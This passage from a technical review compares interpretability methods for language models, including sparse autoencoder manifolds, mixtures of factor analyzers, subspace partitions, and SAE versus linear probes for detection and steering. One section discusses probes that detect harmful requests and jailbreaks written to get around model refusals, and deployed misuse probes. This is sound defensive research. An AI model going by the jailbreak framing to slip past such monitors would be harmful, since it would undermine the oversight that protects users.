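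Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They report that bracket depth, the number of brackets enclosing a piece of text, has a one-dimensional manifold that SAE features tile cleanly. In the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the 20 features that varied most with depth responded strongly to particular depths.

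The numerical evidence for this curve is weaker. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 differed clearly, so one component can account for over 90% of the variance just by separating depth 0 from the rest. Probes for depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53–57% accurate on new data. Column position in a table is a better example of a one-dimensional shape, since its probes were 98–99.6% accurate on new data and one component again accounted for over 90% of the variance.

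Bassi and Tomar found no orderly curve for the size of numbers, measured in powers of ten. Capturing 90% of the variance took four or five components. Up to 12 of the top 20 features responded to particular sizes, but their responses were erratic, and none rose or fell steadily with size. The erratic responses are better evidence against tiling than the lack of steadily rising features, which doesn't count against it by itself because a tile in the middle of the range should rise and then fall.

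Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves arise when a model can read the quantity from the current token. This explanation fits bracket depth poorly, because depth generally depends on all the earlier brackets. When they replaced the values along each manifold's leading directions with values from other tokens, probe accuracy fell sharply, while replacing random directions usually had almost no effect. This shows that the information is concentrated in the leading directions, but they didn't test whether the models' behaviour depends on that information.

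### Capture, shattering and dilution

The character-count features suggest that an SAE can represent a curve well with a small set of tiles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines whether SAEs do so in general. It distinguishes three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms spans the manifold's subspace and is active everywhere on the manifold.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own stretch, with little overlap.
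- **Dilution:** many redundant atoms overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

An ideal solver will provably capture a manifold that spans k dimensions if the SAE reconstructs it well, k atoms span exactly the right subspace, and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. Fine tiling breaks the similarity condition, since neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.87 when 12 are evenly spaced around a circle. The proof also assumes a better encoder than the usual one-pass design.

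They then built artificial activations, each combining four of 48 known manifolds, and varied how many atoms an SAE could use at once. The SAE captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms. The manifolds shattered when it used fewer and became diluted when it used more.

The team tested five kinds of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many atoms as the layer has dimensions. The concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. For each concept, the team added the most useful atoms one by one and measured how much of the manifold those atoms could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs had mostly diluted the manifolds. Among the features for years, some responded to the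 last digit, activating once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

A few principal components were enough to describe the same shapes. But the team computed them from prompts that varied one chosen concept, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text with no concept chosen in advance.

### Putting the pieces back together

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, researchers must identify which atoms belong together. Grouping them by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, works when neighbouring atoms point in similar directions. It can fail when only four atoms cover a circle, because neighbouring atoms are then perpendicular.

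The team behind the Llama experiments instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 when atom i is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often an atom is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two atoms after allowing for all the others. Captured manifolds give positive links, because their atoms are active together. Shattered ones give negative links, because one tile being active means that the others usually aren't. Diluted ones give a mixture. The method groups atoms with strong links of either sign.

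In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, Ising links and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, and cosine similarity failed to separate them. Across all the atoms of one SAE, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for measurement error in scientific writing.

The test covered only nine features, and negative links between rare atoms are hard to detect. Two unrelated atoms that are each active once in 10,000 tokens would be active together only about five times in 500 million tokens, so finding no overlap is weak evidence of a negative link. The team calls this kind of regrouping a workaround until researchers have methods that look for manifolds directly.

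### Do manifolds explain the earlier failures?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* also argues that manifolds could explain why SAEs trained with different seeds find different features, since many tilings of the same shape are equally good. But this explains little of the disagreement on a plain circle. With four or more evenly spaced atoms, every atom in one tiling is within 45 degrees of an atom in any other tiling with the same number of atoms, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707, just above the threshold of 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues used for a match. Tilings can differ more on manifolds with more dimensions.

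The team compared different kinds of SAE. The atoms' directions matched poorly, but the SAEs' activations on points from a given manifold matched well. This supports the idea that SAEs can capture the same shape using different atoms. It doesn't directly test the effect of random seeds, because the SAEs differed in design.

A second argument concerns steering. If an activation is at (1, 0) on a circle, pushing it by 1 along an atom at (0, 1) turns it by 45 degrees but increases its length from 1 to 1.41. A push of 3 turns it by 72 degrees and increases its length to 3.16. No push along this atom alone can turn the activation all the way to the atom's direction, and every push moves it off the circle. Gurnee and colleagues instead subtracted one average and added another, which can move the activation along the curve.

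In its own steering experiments, the team moved activations between averages within the leading principal components, and the outputs changed smoothly, for instance from one temperature word to another. These results show that steering along a manifold can work, but not that curvature is why steering with single atoms often fails. The outputs also changed smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday, which seems to conflict with the seven separate states that Gupta and colleagues found. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since the team steered at layer 19 and Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes near the output.

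### Do manifolds use up a larger dictionary?

Researchers often enlarge a dictionary to find rarer features. Michaud and colleagues worked out when the extra atoms might instead go to manifolds that the SAE has already found. An ordinary feature needs only one atom, but a manifold can use many, each of which lowers the loss a little further. If the manifold is common enough, adding atoms to it can lower the training loss more than using them to find rare features.

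In their model, the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n atoms is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α and every feature is a manifold, the number of features that an SAE with N atoms finds grows as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many atoms would find only five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause this shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

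The outcome changes when a feature's strength varies as well as its position on the manifold, which is probably more realistic. In the experiments of Michaud and colleagues, the loss then stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because of the one-pass encoder. If a circle has a fixed radius, an atom with a negative bias can be active on only a narrow arc of it. If the radius varies with the feature's strength, the same atom is active on too much of the circle when the feature is strong and on none of it when the feature is weak. Without a bias, a ReLU detector is active on half the circle.

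Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case applies to real SAEs. In public SAEs for Gemma 2, few atoms had a near-duplicate direction, which is evidence against very fine tiling. Near-duplicates were common in an SAE for the image classifier Inception-v1, but some may have been copies of the same atom. In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues identified ten features for the character count out of 10 million, and similar ones appeared in dictionaries of other sizes. However, they selected features that varied smoothly and strongly with the count, so they could have missed narrower or weaker tiles.

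## Can one description combine discrete regions with local statistics?

Gurnee and colleagues needed both kinds of description to explain line breaks, because they used the features to decide what to average and found the curve in the averages. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) combines the two in one model. It divides activation space into regions, each with its own mean and covariance, and describes an activation by its region and its position within that region. Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described the method in 1996, and Shafran and colleagues believe they are the first to apply it to language models.

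### A region and a position inside it

An MFA assumes that each activation a arises in two steps. The first picks region k with probability πₖ. The second produces

a = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's mean, or centroid. The matrix Wₖ has a few columns, called loadings, and z holds one random strength for each loading, with mean 0 and variance 1. The last term, ε, is independent noise in each coordinate, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ that all regions share. The covariance within the region is therefore

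Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

For a model with 2,304 dimensions, a Wₖ with ten loadings has 23,040 entries, while a full covariance matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an activation belongs to region k:

P(k | a) = πₖN(a; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(a; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where N is the Gaussian density. Within the region, the best estimate of the strengths is

ẑ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(a − μₖ)

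Suppose two equally common regions in a plane have centroids (2, 1) and (6, 4). Each has a single loading, (3, 0), and noise variance 1 in both coordinates, so its total variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The activation (6, 1) is 4 units from the first centroid and only 3 from the second, so k-means would put it in the second region. But the squared Mahalanobis distances are 16/10 = 1.6 and 9/1 = 9, which gives the first region a probability of 0.98. The strength is ẑ = (3 × 4)/(1 + 9) = 1.2, and the decomposition is

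(6, 1) ≈ (2, 1) + 1.2 × (3, 0) = (5.6, 1)

The model attributes the remaining 0.4 to noise.

Researchers can intervene on either part:

- **Moving towards a centroid:** a′ = (1 − α)a + αμₖ, with α between 0 and 1
- **Adding a local offset:** a′ = a + Wₖv, with v chosen by the researcher

Moving (6, 1) halfway to the second centroid gives (6, 2.5), which belongs to the second region with probability 0.69. Adding the first region's offset with v = −1 gives (3, 1), which stays in the first region.

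### Why the loadings are not features

Rotating a region's loadings doesn't change its covariance, just as rotating a dictionary doesn't change the covariance of a whole layer. For example, the loadings (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) describe the same region as (3, 3, 0)/√2 and (−3, 3, 0)/√2. Both pairs span the same plane, so we can identify the plane from the data but can't tell which pair is correct. The centroids don't have this ambiguity, because moving one changes how well the model fits.

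Shafran and colleagues labelled individual loadings. In a Llama region about film and television, moving towards the centroid promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One loading promotes fantasy words, and another promotes words about spies and detectives. These labels show that the region's subspace separates genres, but another training run could find different axes in the same subspace, so Shafran and colleagues treat such examples as qualitative evidence.

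### What an SAE gives up, and what it gets

An SAE also divides activation space into regions. All activations that switch on the same atoms are reconstructed with the same linear map plus a constant. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any given regions, the description of this general kind with the lowest squared error uses each region's mean and top principal components. An MFA uses almost the same description, but it separates out noise. Shafran and colleagues also gave every region ten loadings, whereas the best number depends on how many directions the region varies in.

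An SAE describes the same regions less accurately because it must build all of them from one shared set of atoms. But an atom is the same direction wherever it is active. In an MFA, the first coordinate in one region is unrelated to the first coordinate in another, so if two regions each have a direction for "plural", the description doesn't connect them.

In practice, an SAE has far more regions than an MFA. Choosing 4 active atoms from 100 allows 3.9 million combinations. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstructed activations better in every setting, but in their own figures, the largest MFA had a lower error than the SAE at one of the two layers they tested in each model and a higher error at the other. The largest MFA stores 352,000 vectors, counting centroids and loadings, compared with about 65,000 atoms in the Gemma SAE.

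### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 large MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each one on 100 million activations on the Pile, a large collection of text. They placed the initial centroids by running k-means on 4 million activations, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make the training activations as probable as possible.

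Some regions are narrow. One covers the word "National", and within it one loading promotes sports words while another promotes words for political bodies. Other regions cover a broad theme. In Gemma, regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, but in Llama most remained broad even with 32,000 regions.

An MFA can still split a broad concept across several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, have separate regions in a neighbourhood about emotions. For each of 670 regions, a language model judged whether the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Researchers therefore have to group related regions themselves, and distances between centroids are a natural starting point.

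### Swapping one variable at a time

Shafran and colleagues ran the city and multiple-choice tests from MIB to find out whether regions and loadings match variables the network uses. They trained small MFAs on the benchmark's training prompts instead of using the large ones. These had 25 or 50 regions for cities and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and they reported results for the best settings. A learned mask selected which centroids and loadings to swap. The table gives percentages of correct outcomes.

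| Variable | Llama-3.1, full MFA | Gemma-2, full MFA | Gemma-2, centroids only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 81.6 | 85.7 | 86 |
| Language | 67.3 | 64.0 | 64 |
| Country | 62.8 | 60.0 | 59 |
| Multiple choice | 70.5 | 80.2 | 39 |

On the city attributes, MFAs beat PCA by 7–16 points and SAEs by 4–14. PCA is the fairer comparison, because the SAEs were trained on general text rather than these prompts. For continent, MFAs also scored slightly higher than DAS, even though DAS uses labels to shape its subspace. MFAs did less well on multiple choice, where they scored only about three points higher than swapping the whole activation, and lower than PCA in Llama.

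Shafran and colleagues conclude from the last column that the region carries the facts about cities, while the position of the correct answer also depends on variation within a region. But in another of their controls, a single factor analysis, which has loadings but no division into regions, matched the MFA on the city attributes. Regions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for those attributes.

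The single factor analysis scored only 35% on multiple choice in both models. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for local descriptions, but PCA, which also has no regions, scored more than twice as high. The factor analysis had at most 50 loadings, so it may have scored low because it had too few dimensions.

The scores also vary surprisingly little with depth. In Llama, the MFA got at least 74% on continent at 30 of the 32 layers, including 80% at the first, where the model has done little computation that could identify a city's continent. The SAE scores ranged from 48% to 71%. Assigning an activation to a region is a nonlinear step, so the MFA itself may be learning the variable rather than finding it in the model, a risk Arad and colleagues pointed out. The MFA results need a control for this before anyone can treat them as evidence about where the model represents continents.

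### Steering towards a centroid

Shafran and colleagues compared steering with 250 randomly chosen centroids per layer to steering with 250 SAE features. A language model scored each continuation for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. Centroids had about twice the median score of SAE features in Gemma. In Llama, they scored about a third higher on average, though not at layer 8. They also beat mean differences in most settings. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of these methods, as did ReFT-r1, a direction trained with labelled examples. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

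The results depend on how the intervention uses the centroids. In a smaller test on Gemma, moving activations towards centroids scored 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, while adding the centroids to the activations scored 0.12. Adding SAE features scored 0.20. A centroid is a position in activation space, so adding it to an activation that is already far from the origin overshoots.

Moving towards a centroid shrinks everything else in the activation by a factor of 1 − α, which may be why the steered text was usually less fluent. At the later Gemma layer, fluency was 0.85–0.90 for MFAs and 1.00 for SAEs. The comparison also used different concepts for the two methods, each with its own automatic labels. A broad theme like sleep may be easier to promote, and easier for a judge to recognise, than a narrow SAE feature.

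### Is the description easier to interpret?

According to Shafran and colleagues, 96% of an average MFA decomposition is interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. Each figure is the share of the total length of the parts that comes from interpretable ones, averaged over 50 activations. But they judged the two methods by different procedures:

- **SAEs:** A language model decided whether each active feature's existing label was relevant to the token in its context.
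- **MFA offsets:** Graduate students looked at the nearest activations within the region and the farthest ones, and decided whether the nearest shared a concept that the farthest lacked.

An SAE feature with a clear meaning would fail its test if its label were poor. The MFA test doesn't require a label written in advance, and it makes a pattern easier to see by contrasting the nearest activations with the farthest.

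Weighting by length also favours MFAs. A centroid is a full position in activation space, so its length includes whatever all activations have in common. If a centroid has length 10 and the offset has length 3, an interpretable centroid gives a score of 10/13, or 77%, even if the offset is meaningless. The scores therefore can't show that MFAs are three times as interpretable as SAEs, though they do show that an MFA gives a reader only two parts to understand, whereas an SAE often gives dozens.

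### Regions drawn by the network

An MFA places its regions where activations are dense, regardless of what the network does next. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) had earlier proposed taking the regions from the network itself. A ReLU neuron is on at one side of a flat boundary and off at the other. Two neurons with crossing boundaries divide a plane into four regions, and many neurons divide a high-dimensional space into an enormous number of regions, called polytopes. Within one polytope, the network applies the same linear map plus a constant to every activation. A list of which neurons are on identifies the polytope exactly.

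This description is discrete and, for a ReLU network, exactly faithful, but there are too many polytopes to study individually, so researchers use statistics to cluster similar ones. Black and colleagues clustered activations from GPT-2 models and from the image classifier InceptionV1, and most clusters had a single theme. Clustering the on-off lists alone also gave meaningful groups. In InceptionV1, polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, a difference that was absent in an untrained network.

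They also expected boundaries to show where a direction stops having its usual meaning, so lengthening or shortening an activation should change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. The evidence only partly supported this, because the class often changed far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. Some directions in GPT-2 kept one meaning across many polytopes, which supports the global directions that SAEs assume. The proposal was also hard to extend to transformers, because they usually have smooth activation functions and their attention layers multiply activations from different positions.

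### One label for many concepts

Black and colleagues acknowledged that clustering is a poor way to break an activation into parts, because each activation gets only one label. MFAs share this weakness with codebooks. Giving each pairing of 100 words with 100 topics its own region takes 10,000 regions, while a dictionary needs 200 atoms with two active at a time. An MFA can represent the topic with the loadings instead, but then the topic has no label of its own, and the model has to learn its direction separately for every word.

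The probabilities from Bayes' rule must sum to 1, so they can represent uncertainty between two regions but not that an activation fully belongs to both.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the dimensions of activation space instead of the points. They rotate the space and split it into perpendicular subspaces, each meant to hold one group of mutually exclusive features. For example, the previous word can be "the" or "under" but not both. Training minimises the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour, measured separately within each subspace.

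The triangle of three features shows why this can work. Suppose the triangle lies in the horizontal plane and an independent feature is either 1 or −1 along the vertical axis, with one activation for each of the six combinations. If we split the space correctly, into the plane and the vertical axis, every activation coincides with another in each subspace, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are zero. If we instead group the vertical axis with the direction of u₁, the two activations that contain u₁ are each 1.5 from their nearest neighbour in that subspace, which raises the average distance there to 0.5. During training, Huang and Hahn also merge subspaces that still carry a lot of information about each other.

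In GPT-2 Small, four subspaces held different information about one occurrence of the token "a": the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text (about 118) and the topic (licences and permission). An MFA would have to describe all four with one region and one offset.

Huang and Hahn then tested five pieces of information that known GPT-2 mechanisms use, such as the previous token. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 for an even spread across subspaces to nearly 1 for a single subspace. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE features and 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions. They chose their settings using the same tests, which gives their method an advantage.

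They also found separate subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B for two sources of knowledge, the prompt and the model's stored facts. A prompt stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked for the field, so the model could either copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Transferring the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model could have no stored facts, made it always copy. Transferring the same subspace had almost no effect when the invented name replaced only the first mention of Planck, a change that should disrupt copying but not recall.

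A subspace partition has subspaces without preferred axes, like the statistical description, and a fixed list of units that apply to every activation, like the discrete one. But it doesn't list the values each unit can take. Fitting an MFA inside each subspace could supply them. With one subspace for words and another for topics, the example above would need 200 regions instead of 10,000. Neither Huang and Hahn nor Shafran and colleagues tested this combination. A subspace partition also requires the subspaces to be perpendicular, and Huang and Hahn started with units of at least 32 dimensions, which is probably too large for a simple variable such as sentiment.

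## Which description is better for detecting and steering a known concept?

Someone who wants to detect harmful requests, or to make a model write about baseball, already knows the concept and can usually collect examples of it. A probe or a difference of means gets its direction from those examples. An SAE is trained without them, so a researcher has to search its dictionary afterward for a suitable atom. That atom has to outperform both a direction fitted to the examples and methods that don't use activations, such as prompting.

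### Detection on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded the activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text and trained ordinary probes on it. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activation through a public SAE, kept the 16 or 128 atoms whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those strengths. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

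With many SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the baseline on the test set by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues tried every available method, kept the one that did best on validation data, and only then evaluated it on the test data. They started with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They then added SAE probes to these methods and checked whether the test AUC rose.

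With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find this surprising, since an ordinary probe can learn a good direction when examples are plentiful. A dictionary should help more when they are scarce. If one atom already stands for the concept, a handful of examples might be enough to pick it out, while a probe has to fit a weight for every dimension. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways:

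- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% positive examples
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- **Shifted data:** eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language

With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting, although the practitioner chose them for up to 40 datasets. Wrong labels or shifted data make the validation set unreliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

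One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE had an atom for this phrase, with an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the atom did not respond to the French phrase. They also suspected that the SAE probes relied on irrelevant atoms, so on this task and one other, they had a language model rank eight atoms by relevance and kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUC by only 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

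The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B. Probing performance trended slightly upward across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### When SAE probes seemed to win

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset. Their SAE probes used each atom's highest strength anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues at first used only its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the highest strength on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

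The ordinary probes in that comparison still saw only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had given their baseline the highest value of each coordinate instead, but this works poorly, because a single coordinate has little reason to peak where the concept appears. A better baseline learns which tokens to read:

score = Σ wₜ(v·aₜ), with wₜ proportional to exp(q·aₜ)

Here aₜ is the activation at token t, v is the direction used to read the concept, and q is a second learned direction that sets each token's weight wₜ. The weights sum to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens and the concept appears only at the second, so the readings along v are 0, 4 and 0. A probe on the last token scores 0. If the readings along q are 0, 3 and 0, the second token has a weight of 0.91 and the score is 3.6. When Kantamneni and colleagues added probes of this kind, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

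The same doubt applies to a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes did better on safety-related datasets. Those probes also used features from many tokens, while the baselines used only one token. The study recorded only whether each feature was on or off, which did not significantly help when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

SAE atoms had a clearer advantage on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, in which some labels are wrong. The activity of one atom that responded to ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences were in fact ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote overturned 25% of the labels. On the overturned sentences, the single atom was more accurate than a probe on 128 atoms, and that probe was considerably more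 accurate than logistic regression.

This is probably because the SAE was trained without the labels, so the atom could not learn their systematic mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a probe is fitted to many examples, which may be why SAEs gave no such benefit in the test with flipped labels. But the advantage was limited to the mislabelled sentences. Overall, all the classifiers were about equally accurate on the corrected labels, and the mistakes could also be found by checking where logistic regression differed from the original labels.

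### Harmful requests and deployed probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A single SAE atom did much worse, and a probe on several atoms fitted the training data but transferred less well to the new kinds of request. Training SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team then deprioritized fundamental SAE research.

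Probes that read activations directly have since gone into use. In January 2026, researchers at Google described misuse probes for the company's Gemini models. The hardest problem they reported was that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which they addressed by changing how a probe combines information from different tokens. This deployment shows that plain probes work well enough to be worth running, but not how they compare with SAEs.

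### How AxBench scores steering

Steering is harder to score than detection, because a push strong enough to force a concept into the text can also ruin the text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts for each SAE from the automatic labels of its features. Each concept came with positive and negative examples for training supervised methods. The steered model then answered ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept.

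A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In a later study that used the same scoring, a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then added a warning about drinking. The response was rated 2, 2 and 1, which gave a score of 1.5. When the model was steered towards China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. That response scored 0 because it was rated 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction.

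The table gives the scores that Wu and colleagues reported for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.186 | 0.143 |

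Prompting used an instruction, written by a language model, to include the concept. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small additions to a model's weights. LoReFT trains a change to the model's activations within a small subspace, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction.

SAEs performed worst, even though every concept was originally the label of an SAE feature. The difference of means beat them clearly at layer 20 but only slightly at layer 31, and both methods did much worse than prompting. The results therefore give little support to either kind of description. Someone who only wants the model to mention baseball has no reason to avoid prompting, even though it has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

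Wu and colleagues also measured how well the methods detected concepts. The SAE feature that had supplied a concept's label detected the concept with an average AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for the difference of means. When they used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that detected the concept best, the AUC rose to 0.917. But these features were about as effective for steering as the original ones, with an average score of 0.157 compared with 0.165 across all four combinations of model and layer. Evidently, improving detection does not always improve steering, as Sadeghi and Becker also found for probes and mean differences.

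### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench picked the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens in the text, from output features, which make certain tokens more likely to come next. For each atom, they use the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most.

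The input score is the share of the tokens activating a feature most strongly that also appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They take the best-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

(1 − rank/vocabulary size) × probability

then subtract the value of the same formula without the amplification. If the push makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. The test takes one pass through the model and no examples of the concept.

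In Gemma 2, features in the early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the late layers mostly showed the reverse. Few scored high on both. One early feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as though the last word had been "primary". Steering with a late feature for "hair", which had an output score of 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

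Arad and colleagues first counted how many of the 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the count. This was almost certain to happen, because the output score already measures whether a feature promotes those tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because it rates whole answers against a written concept. The AxBench scores were as follows.

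| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement on AxBench's SAE results. At layer 31, most of the improvement appeared without their filter. When they repeated the AxBench experiment unfiltered, they got a score of 0.387, compared with the original 0.140, and the strictest filter added only 0.083. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable language-model judge could explain why their unfiltered score differed from the original. At layer 20, the filter helped more, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546, or 87% of ReFT-r1's score.

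The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the scores for the other methods cover all concepts. In a sample from all layers of Gemma 2, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The results show that a researcher can predict with little compute which features will steer well, but someone whose concept belongs to a discarded feature still has no good way to steer with the SAE.

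### Choosing features and concepts together

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also replaced the automatic labels, using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They then scored the predictions against the real tags, penalising false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counted about as much as ten missed posts.

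They dropped tags with too few posts, then features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B with each pair at 20 different strengths, chose the best strength by cross-validation, and scored the answers as AxBench does. Prompting still scored higher, but on several forums the average was about level with AxBench's figure for LoRA. They report their averages only in charts, but the LoRA scores in AxBench were 0.602 and 0.580.

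The result held up at layer 17, which was not used for any tuning. A similar attempt with SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B did not steer the model well.

Four differences from AxBench make the comparison with LoRA less direct than it looks:

- **Choice of concepts:** AxBench starts with a list of concepts and needs a feature for each. Jørgensen and Hansen searched every combination of feature and tag and kept those that matched best, so a concept with no good feature dropped out.
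- **Kind of concept:** Tags are short and name popular topics. Automatic labels can be as awkward as "references to API requests and their parameters in code snippets", which is hard to work into an answer about French greetings.
- **Strength:** Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength for each pair on 20 instructions. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues also chose it separately for each concept, with fewer instructions.
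- **Reference score:** They took the LoRA figure from AxBench and did not train LoRA on their own concepts.

The kind of concept clearly matters, because prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the automatic labels. LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too, in which case SAEs would not have caught up with it. The strength probably matters less, because when Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their automatic labels, the scores largely matched AxBench's low ones.

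In one control, they restored the automatic labels of the features their procedure had selected and compared these features with random ones. The selected features still steered better, even when the selection had not used the output score, so part of the improvement comes from the features themselves rather than their labels. The control isn't perfect, because a feature that matches a popular topic well may also have received a better automatic label.

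This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by how well they detect a concept did not help steering. The results may differ because Jørgensen and Hansen could discard most concepts. The best 50 pairs in a dictionary of 131,000 atoms are likely to be unusually clean, while the best detector for a given concept may be mediocre or may only respond to words in the input. Jørgensen and Hansen were themselves surprised that removing the output score made so little difference.

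### The same examples for both methods

A fairer test of directions would give the SAE and the difference of means the same examples. Xie did this by choosing an SAE atom using the same paired prompts that produced the mean-difference vectors. Xie listed the atoms most active at the last token when the instruction was present, discarded those that were also among the most active without it, and steered with one of the rest.

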